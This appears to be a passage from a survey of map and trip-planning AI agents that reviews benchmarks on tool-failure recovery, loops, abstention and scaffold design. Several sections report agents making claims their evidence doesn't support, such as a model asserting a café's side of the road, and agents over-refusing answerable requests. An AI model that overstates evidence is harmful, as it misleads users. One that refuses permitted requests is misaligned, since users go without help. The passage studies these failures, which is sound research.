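Loops also appear in *Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that plan multi-day trips in Chinese cities. The agent gets a short request and a history of what the user has clicked on, saved and booked. It has nine tools, including hotel and restaurant searches and a routing tool.

The researchers read a sample of trajectories and found five recurring kinds of error:

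- plans that ignored real-world limits or the user's preferences
- loops of failed calls to a tool or to the agent's memory
- places that didn't exist in the database
- failure to pick out relevant facts from a long record
- answers in the wrong format

In the loops, the model wrote a badly formed call or passed a wrong argument, ignored the error message and kept failing until the run broke down. Cheng and colleagues don't report what share of the errors were loops. The sample size is also unclear, because they describe 30 trajectories from each of three models, which makes 90, but give the total as 180.

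In the same paper, Cheng and colleagues trained an agent based on Qwen3-8B with a penalty for any run in which a tool or memory call returned an error message. They report that the agent fell into repetitive loops when trained without the penalty. The share of tasks for which it delivered a plan dropped from 96.52% to 86.70%, or by about 236 of the 2,400 test tasks.

The share of plans that met every requirement barely changed, from 4.75% to 4.32%, which is about ten tasks. Avoiding loops gave many more users a plan, but almost all the plans still failed at least one requirement.

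The penalty is the same whether a run has one failed call that the agent corrects or twenty failed calls. The trained agent may therefore have learned to avoid errors, so the experiment doesn't show that it recovers well from them.

An agent can also repeat calls that worked. In one published example, a ReAct agent planning three days in Beijing searched for five-star hotels and then for restaurants serving Hunan cuisine. Around turn 20, having lost track of both results, it searched for hotels and restaurants again. It reached the limit of 25 turns without producing a plan. The second restaurant search had the same arguments as the first, but the second hotel search left out the five-star requirement. A check for identical calls would have caught only the repeated restaurant search.

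### Recovery when a tool stops working

Sometimes the agent's call is correct but the tool is down. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can then find another way to the answer. It contains 830 questions about databases and 4,450 small functions for querying them. Every question has at least two solutions that share no functions, such as one function that returns the answer directly and a pair that reach it in two steps.

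The agent finds functions through a text search, reads their descriptions and writes code to call them. In the version with failures, the first suitable function the agent tries always returns an explicit error, such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function." The other solution still works, so an agent that recovered perfectly would perform as well as it does without the failures.

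| Model | Correct without failures (%) | Correct with failures (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4 | 41.1 | −30.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1 | 35.3 | −28.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 38.9 | −25.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 38.4 | −22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3 | 23.3 | −19.0 |

Every model lost between a third and a half of its correct answers. Larger models got more questions right overall, but they weren't more resilient to the failures.

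Wang and colleagues then sorted the failed runs by where they went wrong. The table covers the two models whose failure counts match their accuracy scores.

| Where the run failed | Gemini 2.0 Flash (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The right function never appeared in the search results | 57.1 | 52.6 |
| It appeared, but the agent never used it | 25.5 | 24.6 |
| The agent found only part of the chain, or used it in the wrong order | 12.3 | 8.6 |
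| The agent tried the right function but couldn't make it work | 6.1 | 14.1 |

More than half of the failures were therefore in finding a replacement, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to map agents, because they usually have a dozen tools or fewer, all described in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues listed only the three relevant functions in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 lost little accuracy to the failures. The functions also had meaningless names, so the model couldn't guess what they did, as it could with a name like TravelTime.

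Two other differences make recovery harder with map tools. The error messages in this test always include an instruction to try something else, while a map service may return an empty list or an unexplained error. Another solution also always exists in the test, but may not with map tools. If TravelTime is down, Directions may still give a duration, but if PlaceDetails is the agent's only source of opening hours, the agent may have no alternative.

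All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and Wang and colleagues ran only preliminary tests on reasoning models. Their results are good evidence that the five models often failed to change plan after a clear error message, but we can't infer from them how often a current map agent would do the same.

In another version, Wang and colleagues removed every function that could solve the question, so the right response was to give up. Llama 3.3 often stopped before it ran out of turns, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. When a solution was available, runs with correct answers took fewer turns than runs with wrong answers. A long run is therefore a reason for the scaffold to check whether the agent is still making progress, though it may just mean that the question is hard.

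An agent can still give a correct answer after a tool call fails. Li and colleagues found no significant link between how often calls failed and how many tasks succeeded across the 17 models and settings in their main comparison. They suggest that error messages may help a model learn how a tool works. Most models still did worse in runs with errors, although harder tasks probably cause more errors.

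### Giving up too early and widening too far

An agent can also stop when one more search would have found the answer. Li and colleagues suspect that models end some tasks before exploring enough, and say Gemini 2.5 may give up early, but they don't count these cases. In Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg's test on GitHub, allowing more searches greatly improved Gemini 3 Flash's results.

One empty map search is weak evidence that a place doesn't exist. If a user asks for a vegan bakery within 500 metres of a hotel, a search for "vegan bakery" may return nothing because no shop uses that phrase in its listing. A search for "bakery" might return four shops, and the agent can then check each one for vegan products.

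The agent should also check that it searched the right place. It can do this easily by searching the same area for something almost certainly there, such as a restaurant in a city centre. If that search also returns nothing, the problem is probably the coordinates or the tool.

When a search returns nothing, trying another keyword keeps the user's question the same, but widening the radius may change it. If the user asked for a bakery "near the hotel" and the agent chose a 500-metre radius itself, it can reasonably try a kilometre. If the user asked for a bakery within 500 metres, one 900 metres away doesn't meet the request, but the agent can still mention it after saying that it found nothing within the limit.

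Doubling the search radius quadruples the search area. In a busy district, the agent may go from no results to more than the service will return, and the closest match could be missing if the results aren't sorted by distance.

Removing a filter causes similar problems. A search without "open now" may return a closed pharmacy to someone who needs medicine tonight. When the user asks how many shopping malls lie within 500 metres of Berlin Cathedral, an empty list from a correct search means the answer is zero, and widening the search would make the answer wrong.

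### What a step limit does to the score

MobilityBench limits agents to ten steps, partly to stop loops, but this leaves few steps for recovering from errors. If the scaffold allows one call per step, MapEval's Tokyo question takes five place searches, perhaps four walking-time lookups and a final answer. That uses all ten steps, so a single retry would leave no step for the answer.

Song and colleagues' main results don't show how many runs reached the step limit, but their smallest model, Qwen3-4B, may often have repeated calls until it ran out of steps. As a ReAct agent, it read an average of 26,079 tokens per question, while the three larger Qwen3 models read between 15,000 and 15,600. More than half of its steps matched nothing in the reference solution, and it had by far the lowest delivery rate. Under plan-and-execute, it read only 13,613 tokens and its delivery rate was 14 points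 higher. Long detours could also explain these figures.

A higher step limit helps an agent that is still making progress, but an agent in a loop will only make more useless calls. The scaffold can instead reserve the last step for an answer. On a multiple-choice test, even a guess would raise the expected score. With about four options per question, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have gained roughly four correct answers by guessing on its 16 unfinished runs, a little over one percentage point. A real user would be better off being told what the agent couldn't find than getting a guess.

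MobilityBench is also a limited test of recovery. Its replay sandbox removes live rate limits, and a sensible second search may fail because nobody recorded a response to it. If Song and colleagues apply their definition of delivery literally, an agent that corrects a failed call and then answers the question gets no credit for delivery.

### A recovery procedure

The scaffold can enforce most of the right behaviour with a short procedure. The limits below of two retries and three changes are only examples.

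```
before each call:
    if the same tool and arguments already gave a result
    other than a timeout or rate limit:
        don't send the call
        show the model the earlier result
        ask it to change the call or answer

after each call:
    data returned           continue
    timeout or rate limit   wait, then resend unchanged, at most 2 times
    rejected call           correct the argument that broke the rule
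    "no route"              check both places, then the travel mode
    empty list              check the location, then the search terms;
                            if both are right, accept "none"

for each piece of information:
    change one argument at a time, at most 3 times

if the retries or changes run out, or only one step is left:
    report what the agent found and what it couldn't check
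```

The scaffold has to classify a response by its content as well as its status code, since some map servers report a failed lookup as a success. It should also put arguments into a standard form before comparing them, so that it recognizes a repeated call even if the capitalization or the sixth decimal place of a coordinate has changed. To catch near-repeats like the second hotel search in Beijing, it can count consecutive searches that return no new place IDs.

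Changing one argument at a time shows the agent which change produced a result. If it changes the keyword, doubles the radius and drops the opening-hours filter all at once, it may find a shop without knowing which of the user's conditions it had to give up.

The tool can help by suggesting a correction. In Wang and colleagues' test, when a text value matches nothing, some functions look for a similar entry in the database and offer it as a "Did you mean" suggestion. A map search could do the same for a misspelt street, but the agent would have to check the suggestion, because a similar name may belong to a different place.

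The agent's final report should distinguish between a search that found nothing and one that failed. If the agent writes "The map lists no pharmacy within 500 metres", the user may decide to look further away. A user who reads "The map service didn't respond, so I couldn't check" can try again in a few minutes.

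## Final answers that the evidence does not support

An agent's final answer can contradict the evidence it gathered or go beyond it. If a user asks for a quiet restaurant with parking, the agent may recommend one without parking, or claim that a restaurant has parking when no tool returned that information. It may call a restaurant quiet when the map has no information about noise. It may also report that it found nothing when its results included a suitable place.

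Unsupported claims are common even among recent models. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to assign a main cause to each failed run on LiveGeo's unchanging tasks, and an independent review to check those assignments. In 37.3% of the failed runs, the largest group, the main cause was that the agent made geographic claims without evidence. In another 16.1%, it was that the agent failed to verify which candidate was right.

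### A coffee shop on the left side of the road

In one MapEval question, a coffee shop has to be "on the left side of my driving path" from a home near Petaling Jaya to an office in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysians drive on the left, so a café on that side is easier to stop at. The question is unanswerable because the supplied data gives only three routes and the addresses and ratings of cafés near both ends.

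Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a café called The Lemon Tree and wrote that it was on the left. It justified this with the café's address on a street near the start of the drive, its rating of 4 from 836 people and its moderate prices, none of which shows which side of the road the café is on.

GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B both chose Gwaku Coffee. GPT-4o's reason was that it was on the driving path, and Gemma's was similar. Neither answer mentioned the left side. A careful user might notice that these answers leave out part of the question, but Claude's answer gives the user no reason to check. The models were working from supplied text, so the mistakes can't have come from a failed search.

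With different data, the question would be answerable. If the agent had the exact shape of the route, it could take the direction of travel at the point nearest the café, (d₁, d₂), and the direction from that point to the café, (c₁, c₂), with east first and north second in each pair. The café is on the left if:

```
d₁·c₂ − d₂·c₁ > 0
```

For a driver heading east, (1, 0), and a café to the north, (0, 1), the cross product is positive 1, so the café is on the left. An agent that has only addresses and travel times should say that it can't tell which side the café is on.

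### How often agents recognise an impossible request

On the 20 unanswerable questions in MapEval-API, the agents that Dihan and colleagues tested with tools scored between 5% (GPT-4o mini) and 65% (Gemini 1.5 Pro). These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. They are also imprecise because there are so few questions, and 13 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. The human test-takers, who were given the data, also scored 65%, so some of the questions marked unanswerable may be less clearly so.

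An agent can also score well on unanswerable questions by refusing too readily. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, also refused an answerable question about the distance to Mont Saint-Michel. A test with only unanswerable questions can't distinguish a careful agent from one that always refuses.

In *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, Cheng and colleagues tested newer models on 100 real Amap requests that the agent couldn't fulfil, because it lacked a suitable tool or necessary context or because the request had no clear aim. The agent had to reply with a fixed marker meaning "unsolved". A September 2025 version of Kimi K2 did this on 94% of the requests, GPT-5.1 on 80%, DeepSeek-V3.2 on 51% and GPT-4.1 on 35%. The order was different on requests that agents could fulfil, where DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best scores and Kimi K2 was well behind.

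Cheng and colleagues included a request only if three models had all labelled it unsolvable. When the same models had to handle these requests as agents, GPT-5.1 flagged 80% of them, Qwen-Plus flagged 84%, and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B flagged only 52%. The prompts were different, but the results suggest that a model may recognise an impossible request when asked directly and still attempt it when acting as an agent.

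In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks involve tools for things like bookings, files and payments rather than maps in particular. The agent can complete one task in each pair. The other has a single change, such as a contradictory instruction, that should make the agent refuse or ask a question. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right.

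On average, the 17 models handled 80.6% of the possible tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the impossible ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. When the change was two conflicting requirements, the averages were 90% for possible tasks and 41% for impossible ones.

Agents often had the decisive information and went ahead anyway. When the problem emerged only during the run, 74% of the failures to stop came after it had appeared in a tool result. Results were similar in LiveGeo's changing world. In one setting, agents that had observed every relevant change made the right final decision in only 43.1% of runs. In 36.4%, they reported the changes correctly but still made the wrong decision.

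### When five requirements out of six are enough

*ATLAS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026; a different team from ReCoQA's) gives the most detailed account of how agents handle requirements in local search. Its 1,200 queries, divided equally among three districts in China, are based on real searches from a navigation platform, with further requirements added by a language model. In 196 of them, the requirements contradict each other, so the agent should report that no place fits.

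The benchmark labels each requirement as a hard constraint if it must hold, or a soft preference if it allows a compromise. It also labels each requirement as objective if it can be checked against a listed fact, or subjective if it needs evidence from reviews. In one example, a user asks for a nearby restaurant that is open now, has parking and is quiet, preferably family-friendly and around ¥60 per person. The first four requirements are hard and the last two are soft. Quietness and family-friendliness are subjective.

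According to the evidence, each of the first four restaurants below meets five of the six requirements. The first two are examples from the paper, and the others follow from its rules.

| Restaurant | What the agent writes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, ¥60 | recommends it | unacceptable, because it breaks a hard constraint |
| Quiet, ¥80 | recommends it and gives the price | acceptable |
| Quiet, ¥80 | recommends it without mentioning the price | unacceptable, because the user doesn't learn about the compromise |
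| No review mentions noise, ¥60 | calls it quiet | unacceptable, because a hard constraint has no evidence |
| Quiet, ¥60 | recommends it | qualified, the highest verdict |

The second and third restaurants could be the same place. The agent needs only one more sentence to make the recommendation acceptable.

These near misses affect three of the benchmark's scores differently. The first is the share of all requirements that the recommended places meet. The second counts the requirements a place meets only if its recommendation as a whole is acceptable or qualified. If an agent recommends the noisy restaurant and the quiet ¥80 one, and states the price of the quiet one, the first score is 10/12 (83%) and the second is 5/12 (42%). The third, the success rate, is the share of satisfiable queries for which the agent gives at least one acceptable or qualified option. Recommending the noisy restaurant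 doesn't lower the success rate here, because the quiet one is enough.

### The ATLAS-Bench results

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 configurations of 11 models. The agents could spend up to five rounds using tools to find places and read reviews. "Met" and "credited" are the first two scores described above.

| Model | Credited (%) | Met (%) | Success rate (%) | Places recommended per satisfiable query | Factual accuracy (%) |
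|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 71.5 | 84.3 | 67.3 | 1.25 | 95.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.3 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 1.88 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.7 | 81.2 | 69.0 | 1.61 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.2 | 78.5 | 80.8 | 1.82 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking | 61.2 | 77.9 | 82.9 | 2.98 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58.3 | 76.1 | 84.0 | 3.09 | 83.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.9 | 75.1 | 85.3 | 3.07 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 55.9 | 74.3 | 82.4 | 2.83 | 79.3 |
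| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 55.9 | 74.2 | 84.7 | 3.38 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55.0 | 73.9 | 75.4 | 2.74 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, thinking | 54.3 | 77.0 | 73.9 | 2.05 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.5 | 70.9 | 73.1 | 2.43 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, thinking | 44.0 | 71.4 | 57.7 | 1.81 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3 | 65.8 | 54.0 | 2.24 | 40.3 |

GPT-6 Luna recommended the fewest places and had the highest credited score. GLM-5.3 recommended more than twice as many places and gave an acceptable option for about 180 more of the 1,004 satisfiable queries. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-6 Luna's low success rate to its tendency not to relax soft preferences.

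Factual accuracy is the share of answers without errors or unsupported claims. GPT-6 Luna's 95.6% is impressive, but its caution probably raised its score, because the measure includes answers that recommend nothing and so make few claims that could be wrong.

The two requirement scores also put limits on how many recommendations were unacceptable. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that were acceptable or qualified, giving more weight to those for queries with more requirements. These recommendations can't meet more requirements than they have, so *a* is at least the credited score. The difference between the met and credited scores comes entirely from unacceptable recommendations, so they make up at least that share:

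```
credited  ≤  a  ≤  1 − (met − credited)

GLM-5.3       56.9%  ≤  a  ≤  81.8%
GPT-6 Luna    71.5%  ≤  a  ≤  87.2%
```

By this measure, between 18% and 43% of GLM-5.3's recommendations were unacceptable, compared with 13% to 29% of GPT-6 Luna's. About one in three of GLM-5.3's recommendations may therefore be unsuitable or lack support.

### Where the agents did worst

The three districts differ greatly in how many places they contain. The scores below are averages over all 14 configurations.

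| | Chaoyang (Beijing) | Huangpu (Shanghai) | Dabancheng (Urumqi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the database | 343,916 | 79,058 | 2,270 |
| Requirements per query | 2.17 | 3.09 | 2.37 |
| Credited (%) | 62.9 | 41.4 | 68.7 |
| Met (%) | 77.1 | 68.8 | 84.0 |
| Success rate (%) | 80.0 | 63.7 | 80.8 |
| Tool calls per query | 6.04 | 6.12 | 3.88 |

Agents did worst in Huangpu, although Chaoyang has four times as many places. The number of requirements is a more likely cause than the number of places, since a place can fail to meet each added requirement. In Huangpu, 27 points of the met score came from unacceptable recommendations, about twice as many as in the other districts. Huangpu also had far more queries with soft objective preferences, such as a target price, so agents had more compromises to disclose.

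Dabancheng required much less searching, but agents there correctly refused only 75.6% of contradictory requests, compared with 87.5% in Chaoyang. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when an agent finds few places, it may settle for an unsuitable one. The test doesn't measure how well agents handle a consistent request that no place meets. That may be harder, because the agent can't detect the problem from the wording alone.

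Agents had the lowest average success rate, 60.4%, on queries that included a hard subjective requirement. The rate was 69.7% for soft subjective requirements, 72.8% for hard objective ones and 75.9% for soft objective ones. An agent can read opening hours from a record, but it may have to judge whether a restaurant is quiet from a few conflicting reviews.

Zhang and colleagues also assigned causes to 1,826 failures. Misunderstanding the request accounted for 33.7%, tool-use errors for 26.2%, poor grounding in the evidence for 22.6% and failure to adapt the search for 17.5%. For the weaker models, tool-use errors were the largest cause, at 35.3%. The share for poor grounding is lower than LiveGeo's 37.3% for unsupported claims, but the two teams used different tasks and categories.

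### Caution and coverage

Whether an agent should recommend an uncertain place depends on what a mistake would cost the user. Let *p* be the probability that the place meets every hard constraint, *B* the benefit if it does, and *C* the cost if it doesn't. If giving no recommendation counts as zero, the agent should recommend the place when:

```
p·B > (1 − p)·C,   or   p > C / (B + C)
```

Suppose someone is looking for a café on a street full of them, and a bad suggestion does a quarter as much harm as a good one does good. The agent should then suggest any café with more than a 20% chance of being suitable. For a wheelchair user who needs step-free access, the harm of a wasted trip might be nine times the benefit of a good suggestion, which raises the threshold to 90%. The first user would probably prefer GLM-5.3's longer lists, and the wheelchair user would probably prefer GPT-6 Luna's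 more cautious answers.

The same person may want an agent to be more cautious at some times than at others. Someone choosing a restaurant for next week can check three suggestions, while someone looking for an open pharmacy at midnight may have time to try only one. An agent can often infer from the request how cautious to be, so developers don't have to set one level of caution for every request.

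The agent can also offer a place that meets most of the requirements and say which one it couldn't confirm. For example, it could say, "I found no restaurant that reviewers describe as quiet. This one meets your other requirements, but no review mentions noise." ATLAS-Bench would count this as unacceptable if the agent returned the restaurant as a recommendation, because there is no evidence that it meets a hard constraint. Many users would still find this answer more useful than an empty one, and it doesn't mislead them.

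Returning more search results may improve coverage but reduce accuracy. With Qwen3.8-27B, raising the number of results per search from 20 to 30 increased the success rate from 77.9% to 82.6% but reduced factual accuracy from 76% to 72%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 100 queries, so each change amounts to about four queries and could be due to chance.

### Needs the user left unspoken

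An answer can meet every stated requirement and still be useless. In an example from *MapSatisfyBench*, a user searches for a hospital near a railway station and then asks, "How can I get there?" A driving route answers the question, but someone who has just arrived by train may not have a car.

*MapSatisfyBench* contains 500 cases based on real map use. It infers each user's needs from the conversation, the user's profile, the time and place, and what the user did afterwards. It includes an unspoken need only if an agent could have inferred it before answering, so an agent doesn't lose marks for missing something that only the user's later behaviour revealed.

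The scores run from 0 to 1. The accepted-response score is the product of the scores for stated and unspoken needs in each case, averaged across cases. It estimates whether a user would accept the answer, but no real users judged them. These are four of the 12 models, without thinking mode.

| Model | Stated needs | Unspoken needs | Facts supported by tools | Accepted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
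| GPT-5.3 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

Of the 12 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most faithful to the tool results, but it had one of the lower accepted-response scores. Checking facts would not fix this, because a correct driving route is still the wrong answer for someone without a car. GPT-5.3 was the judge and the simulated user as well as one of the models tested, so the scores may favour its own answers.

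None of the models often called the tool that returns the user's profile, and all of them took more turns than the benchmark's reference. The benchmark's paper concludes that agents tend to ask the user for information they could have looked up themselves. The models did worst on needs that depended on the time, place or surroundings.

When an agent infers a need that the user hasn't stated, it should state that assumption in its answer. "Assuming you don't have a car, take the bus" lets the user correct a wrong guess. If the agent gives only the bus route, a user with a car may not realise that driving would be faster.

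### Checks before answering

The agent can require a source for every claim before it sends an answer. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, requires each claim to be traced to a tool result, another observation or earlier context. It treats phrases such as "we know that" as warning signs when no verification comes before them.

A program can do part of this checking. In ATLAS-Bench, every search result has an identifier, and a program checks that each identifier cited in the answer appeared in the results and belongs to the recommended place. This catches an invented source or a review of a different restaurant. It wouldn't catch Claude's claim about which side of the road The Lemon Tree is on if the agent cited the café's real record, which has no field for that. To catch it, the check would also have to confirm that the record supports the claim.

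A second check is to test each hard constraint separately. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) describes a verifier that examines the result of each step. It passes a result only if the step achieved its aim, the arguments matched the request, the tool ran properly and the result respects the constraints. Otherwise it sends feedback to the planner. For the restaurant request, a final check could mark each requirement as met, not met or unknown:

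- If a hard constraint is not met, the agent drops the restaurant.
- If a hard constraint is unknown, the agent looks for more evidence and doesn't call the restaurant a match without it.
- If a soft preference is not met or unknown, the agent says so.

If such a check removed every unacceptable recommendation from GLM-5.3's ATLAS-Bench answers and nothing else, the success rate would stay at 85.3%, because the acceptable options would remain. The credited score would rise from 56.9% to at least 69.6% (56.9 divided by the upper limit of 81.8%), close to GPT-6 Luna's 71.5%. A real check would also remove some acceptable recommendations, so the gain would be smaller. But the calculation shows that an agent can search widely and still be selective about what it recommends.

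Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of either check on a map agent. The closest measured effect is from ATLAS-Bench, where thinking mode, which lets a model reason more before it answers, raised the credited scores of three Qwen models by 6 to 8 points. Factual accuracy rose by 14 and 17 points for the two weaker models but by less than one point for Qwen3.8-27B, which used 57% more tokens. The researchers suggest that the models may have verified the requirements more thoroughly, but did not test this separately.

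Asking a model to review its own work may not be enough for it to recognise that a task is impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested agents on formal planning problems, some of which had no solution. The agents recognised this in only 32 of 360 runs (8.9%), and wrongly declared a solvable problem impossible in 1 of 1,440 runs. Self-Refine, a method in which the model revises its own output, used about five times as many tokens as a direct prompt. One model using it recognised 4 of the 10 impossible tasks, which tied for the best result, while agents using a setup called Critic recognised none.

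These planning agents almost never refused wrongly, so they could have been much more cautious. But GPT-6 Luna already fails to return an acceptable option for a third of satisfiable queries, so a stricter check could make it less useful. A fair test of any check has to count both wrong answers and wrong refusals.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes how to create suitable test tasks by removing a tool that a solvable task depends on. For map tools, a tester could ask when a pharmacy closes, once with the tool that returns opening hours and once without it. The agent should give the closing time in the first run and say that it can't check in the second.

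## Redesigning tools, plans and training to reduce errors

Schema validation, calculators, recovery rules and final checks each deal with one kind of error. Developers can also change the whole system by giving the agent different tools, making it plan differently or training the model on map tasks. Published gains are as large as 39 points on MapEval-API, but they are hard to interpret because researchers often changed several things at once and mostly tested models that are now old.

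### Splitting the work between modules

A plain ReAct agent handles the whole question in one loop. With Chameleon, the model starts by choosing a sequence of modules, which might fetch map data, work out a solution and extract the answer. Switching from ReAct to Chameleon raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's MapEval-API score from 27.33% to 49.33%. Accuracy rose on every type of question, and the gains ranged from 10 points on unanswerable questions to 31 points on questions about nearby places.

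The same scaffold did badly with other tools, so a set of modules that suits one task may not suit another. In Geo-OLM, a test on satellite data that Angelidis and colleagues re-analysed, GPT-4o made 21.87% of its tool calls correctly in Chameleon and 74.11% in GeoLLM-Engine, a scaffold built for such data.

In MapAgent, Hasan and colleagues split the work further. A planner divides the question into subgoals and passes those that need map data to a separate map agent, which can call only four map tools. One call to a tool can bundle several requests to Google. The Trip Tool, for example, looks up each place by name and finds the travel times between them. MapEval's ReAct agent would have to make those calls itself and copy the place IDs from one to the next.

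| Scaffold | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | Qwen 2.5 72B (%) | Tokens per question | Seconds per question (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27.33 | 41.56 | not reported | not reported |
| LLMCompiler (runs independent calls in parallel) | 44.75 | 49.63 | not reported | not reported |
| Chameleon | 50.45 | 52.70 | 4,500 | 23 |
| OctoTools | 56.27 | 59.40 | 8,000 | 38 |
| MapAgent | 66.31 | 70.94 | 3,000 | 15 |

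The figures above come from the paper's table. The paper's text gives MapAgent's two scores as roughly 70% and 72%, which are higher than those in the table. The table has a problem too, because MapAgent's 88.24% on questions about a single place isn't a possible score on MapEval's 64 such questions (56 correct would be 87.50% and 57 would be 89.06%), unless it is an average over several runs.

### What the MapAgent ablation shows

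An ablation removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes. Hasan and colleagues tested three versions.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Google's ordinary tools, no hierarchy | 39.37 |
| Composite tools, no hierarchy | 56.39 |
| Composite tools, with the planner and separate map agent | 77.44 |

On these numbers, the composite tools add 17 points and the hierarchy adds another 21. But no version combines the hierarchy with the ordinary tools, so we don't know whether it would help as much without the composite ones.

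The paper also doesn't name the test or the backbone model for this table's three versions, and 77.44% is higher than any overall score it reports for MapAgent on its four tests. None of the three percentages is possible in a single run of 300 questions. The last two fit 75 and 103 correct answers out of 133, and the first fits 50 out of 127, so the versions may not have answered the same questions.

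Even a clean ablation would be hard to interpret, because composite tools change both what the model sees and how it plans. In the Wellington example, Chameleon failed because its one routing call didn't cover every leg of the trip. MapAgent got the travel times for all the legs from a single call, including some it didn't need, so the model could answer correctly without working out in advance which legs to request.

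Bundling also removes the points where an agent might catch an odd result. The Trip Tool returned the impossible one-metre leg in the same block of text as the plausible ones, and the model included it in the total.

MapAgent also had help from its prompt. The module that writes the solution receives five worked examples, whereas Angelidis and colleagues describe MapEval's ReAct agents as working without any. One of the published examples, about the address of a shopping centre in Dhaka, wrongly gives the answer as B when the address retrieved is listed as option A.

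A separate map agent can also report a problem before the rest of the system relies on a bad result. In the scaffold that Zhang and colleagues built for their housing questions, a supervisor gives the map agent any coordinates it has found. The map agent reports an error if the coordinates are missing, insufficient or wrong, or if it can't reach a conclusive answer within a limited number of attempts. It can easily catch missing coordinates, but it usually won't be able to tell when valid coordinates belong to the wrong housing complex.

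Dividing the work among agents saved tokens for MapAgent, but it can also use more. In GeoLLM-Squad, another satellite-data test in the re-analysis by Angelidis and colleagues, a team of agents got 60.29% of the steps right, compared with 43.32% for a single agent, but used 3.5 times as many tokens.

### Checking a plan before running it

Bao and colleagues designed Spatial-Agent, a scaffold that has the model write its plan as a graph. Each node is a piece of information, and each arrow shows which piece the agent needs to get the next. The scaffold can check the plan's structure before it makes any map calls.

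One of the paper's examples is "What is the driving time from my hotel to the nearest coffee shop?" The question mentions a hotel, a coffee shop and a driving time. To complete the plan, the model has to add two things that the user didn't mention, a road network and a route. A plan built from Spatial-Agent's operations could look like this:

```
hotel name             →  coordinates            geocoder
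coordinates            →  nearby coffee shops    place search
coffee shops           →  nearest coffee shop    distance comparison
hotel + coffee shop    →  route                  routing
route                  →  driving time           read the duration
```

A valid plan has to meet five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | A plan that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles | No step depends on its own result | Needs the route to choose the shop, and the shop to compute the route |
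| Order of roles | Steps that narrow the choice come before the final measurement | Measures the driving time, then chooses the shop |
| Matching types | Each result is something the next step can use | Tries to read a duration from a list of shops |
| Available data | The tools can carry out every step | Includes the length of the queue, which no tool returns |
| Connection | Every step lies on a path from the starting information to the answer | Looks up the weather and never uses it |

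These conditions catch missing steps and steps in an impossible order. A plan can still pass if it uses the wrong place, such as another hotel with the same name, or compares straight-line distances instead of driving distances.

Bao and colleagues compared Spatial-Agent with other methods using GPT-4o mini. Angelidis and colleagues point out that the published overall scores are unweighted averages of four category scores. The table also gives the number of correct answers, calculated from the category scores, and the model cost per correct answer, which Angelidis and colleagues derived from token use.

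| Method | Published score (%) | Correct out of 280 | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 32.23 | 90 | $0.0008 |
| ReAct | 32.98 | 90 | $0.0047 |
| Reflexion | 38.29 | 104 | $0.0063 |
| Spatial-Agent without templates | 39.32 | 108 | not reported |
| Plan-and-Solve | 41.17 | 113 | not reported |
| Spatial-Agent | 45.15 | 124 | $0.0050 |

ReAct answered the same number of questions correctly as the model did without tools. The tools helped on facts about single places (39 correct with tools, 29 without) but hurt on questions about nearby places (19 with tools, 27 without).

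In Reflexion, the model reviews its failed attempts and tries again. Reflexion produced 14 more correct answers than ReAct, but a retry can also turn a missing answer into a wrong one. On UnivEARTH, a test on satellite data in the same re-analysis, two rounds of Reflexion raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct answers from 40.0% to 64.5% of all questions and its wrong answers from 15.7% to 26.0%. Among the questions it answered, the share it got right stayed almost the same.

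Spatial-Agent got 11 more of the 280 questions right than Plan-and-Solve, in which the model writes an overall plan before it starts. A difference that small could be chance. Spatial-Agent's advantage also depends on its templates, which are ready-made outlines for common kinds of question. Without them, it got five fewer questions right than Plan-and-Solve.

The templates closely match the types of question in MapEval. For example, one works out the latest departure time before a deadline, another turns a bearing into a compass direction, and a third extracts manoeuvres from driving instructions. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the library may not cover every type of question. Their scaffold also has operations that MapEval's original tools lack, including a solver for trips with opening hours, and they don't say whether the ReAct and Reflexion agents had them too.

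### Whether the map service is the bottleneck

Bao and colleagues examined 68 Spatial-Agent failures and found that about four-fifths involved poor map data or mismatched search results. Only 7 came from misunderstanding the question, and none came from building the graph. They conclude that the main bottleneck is the map service rather than the agent's reasoning.

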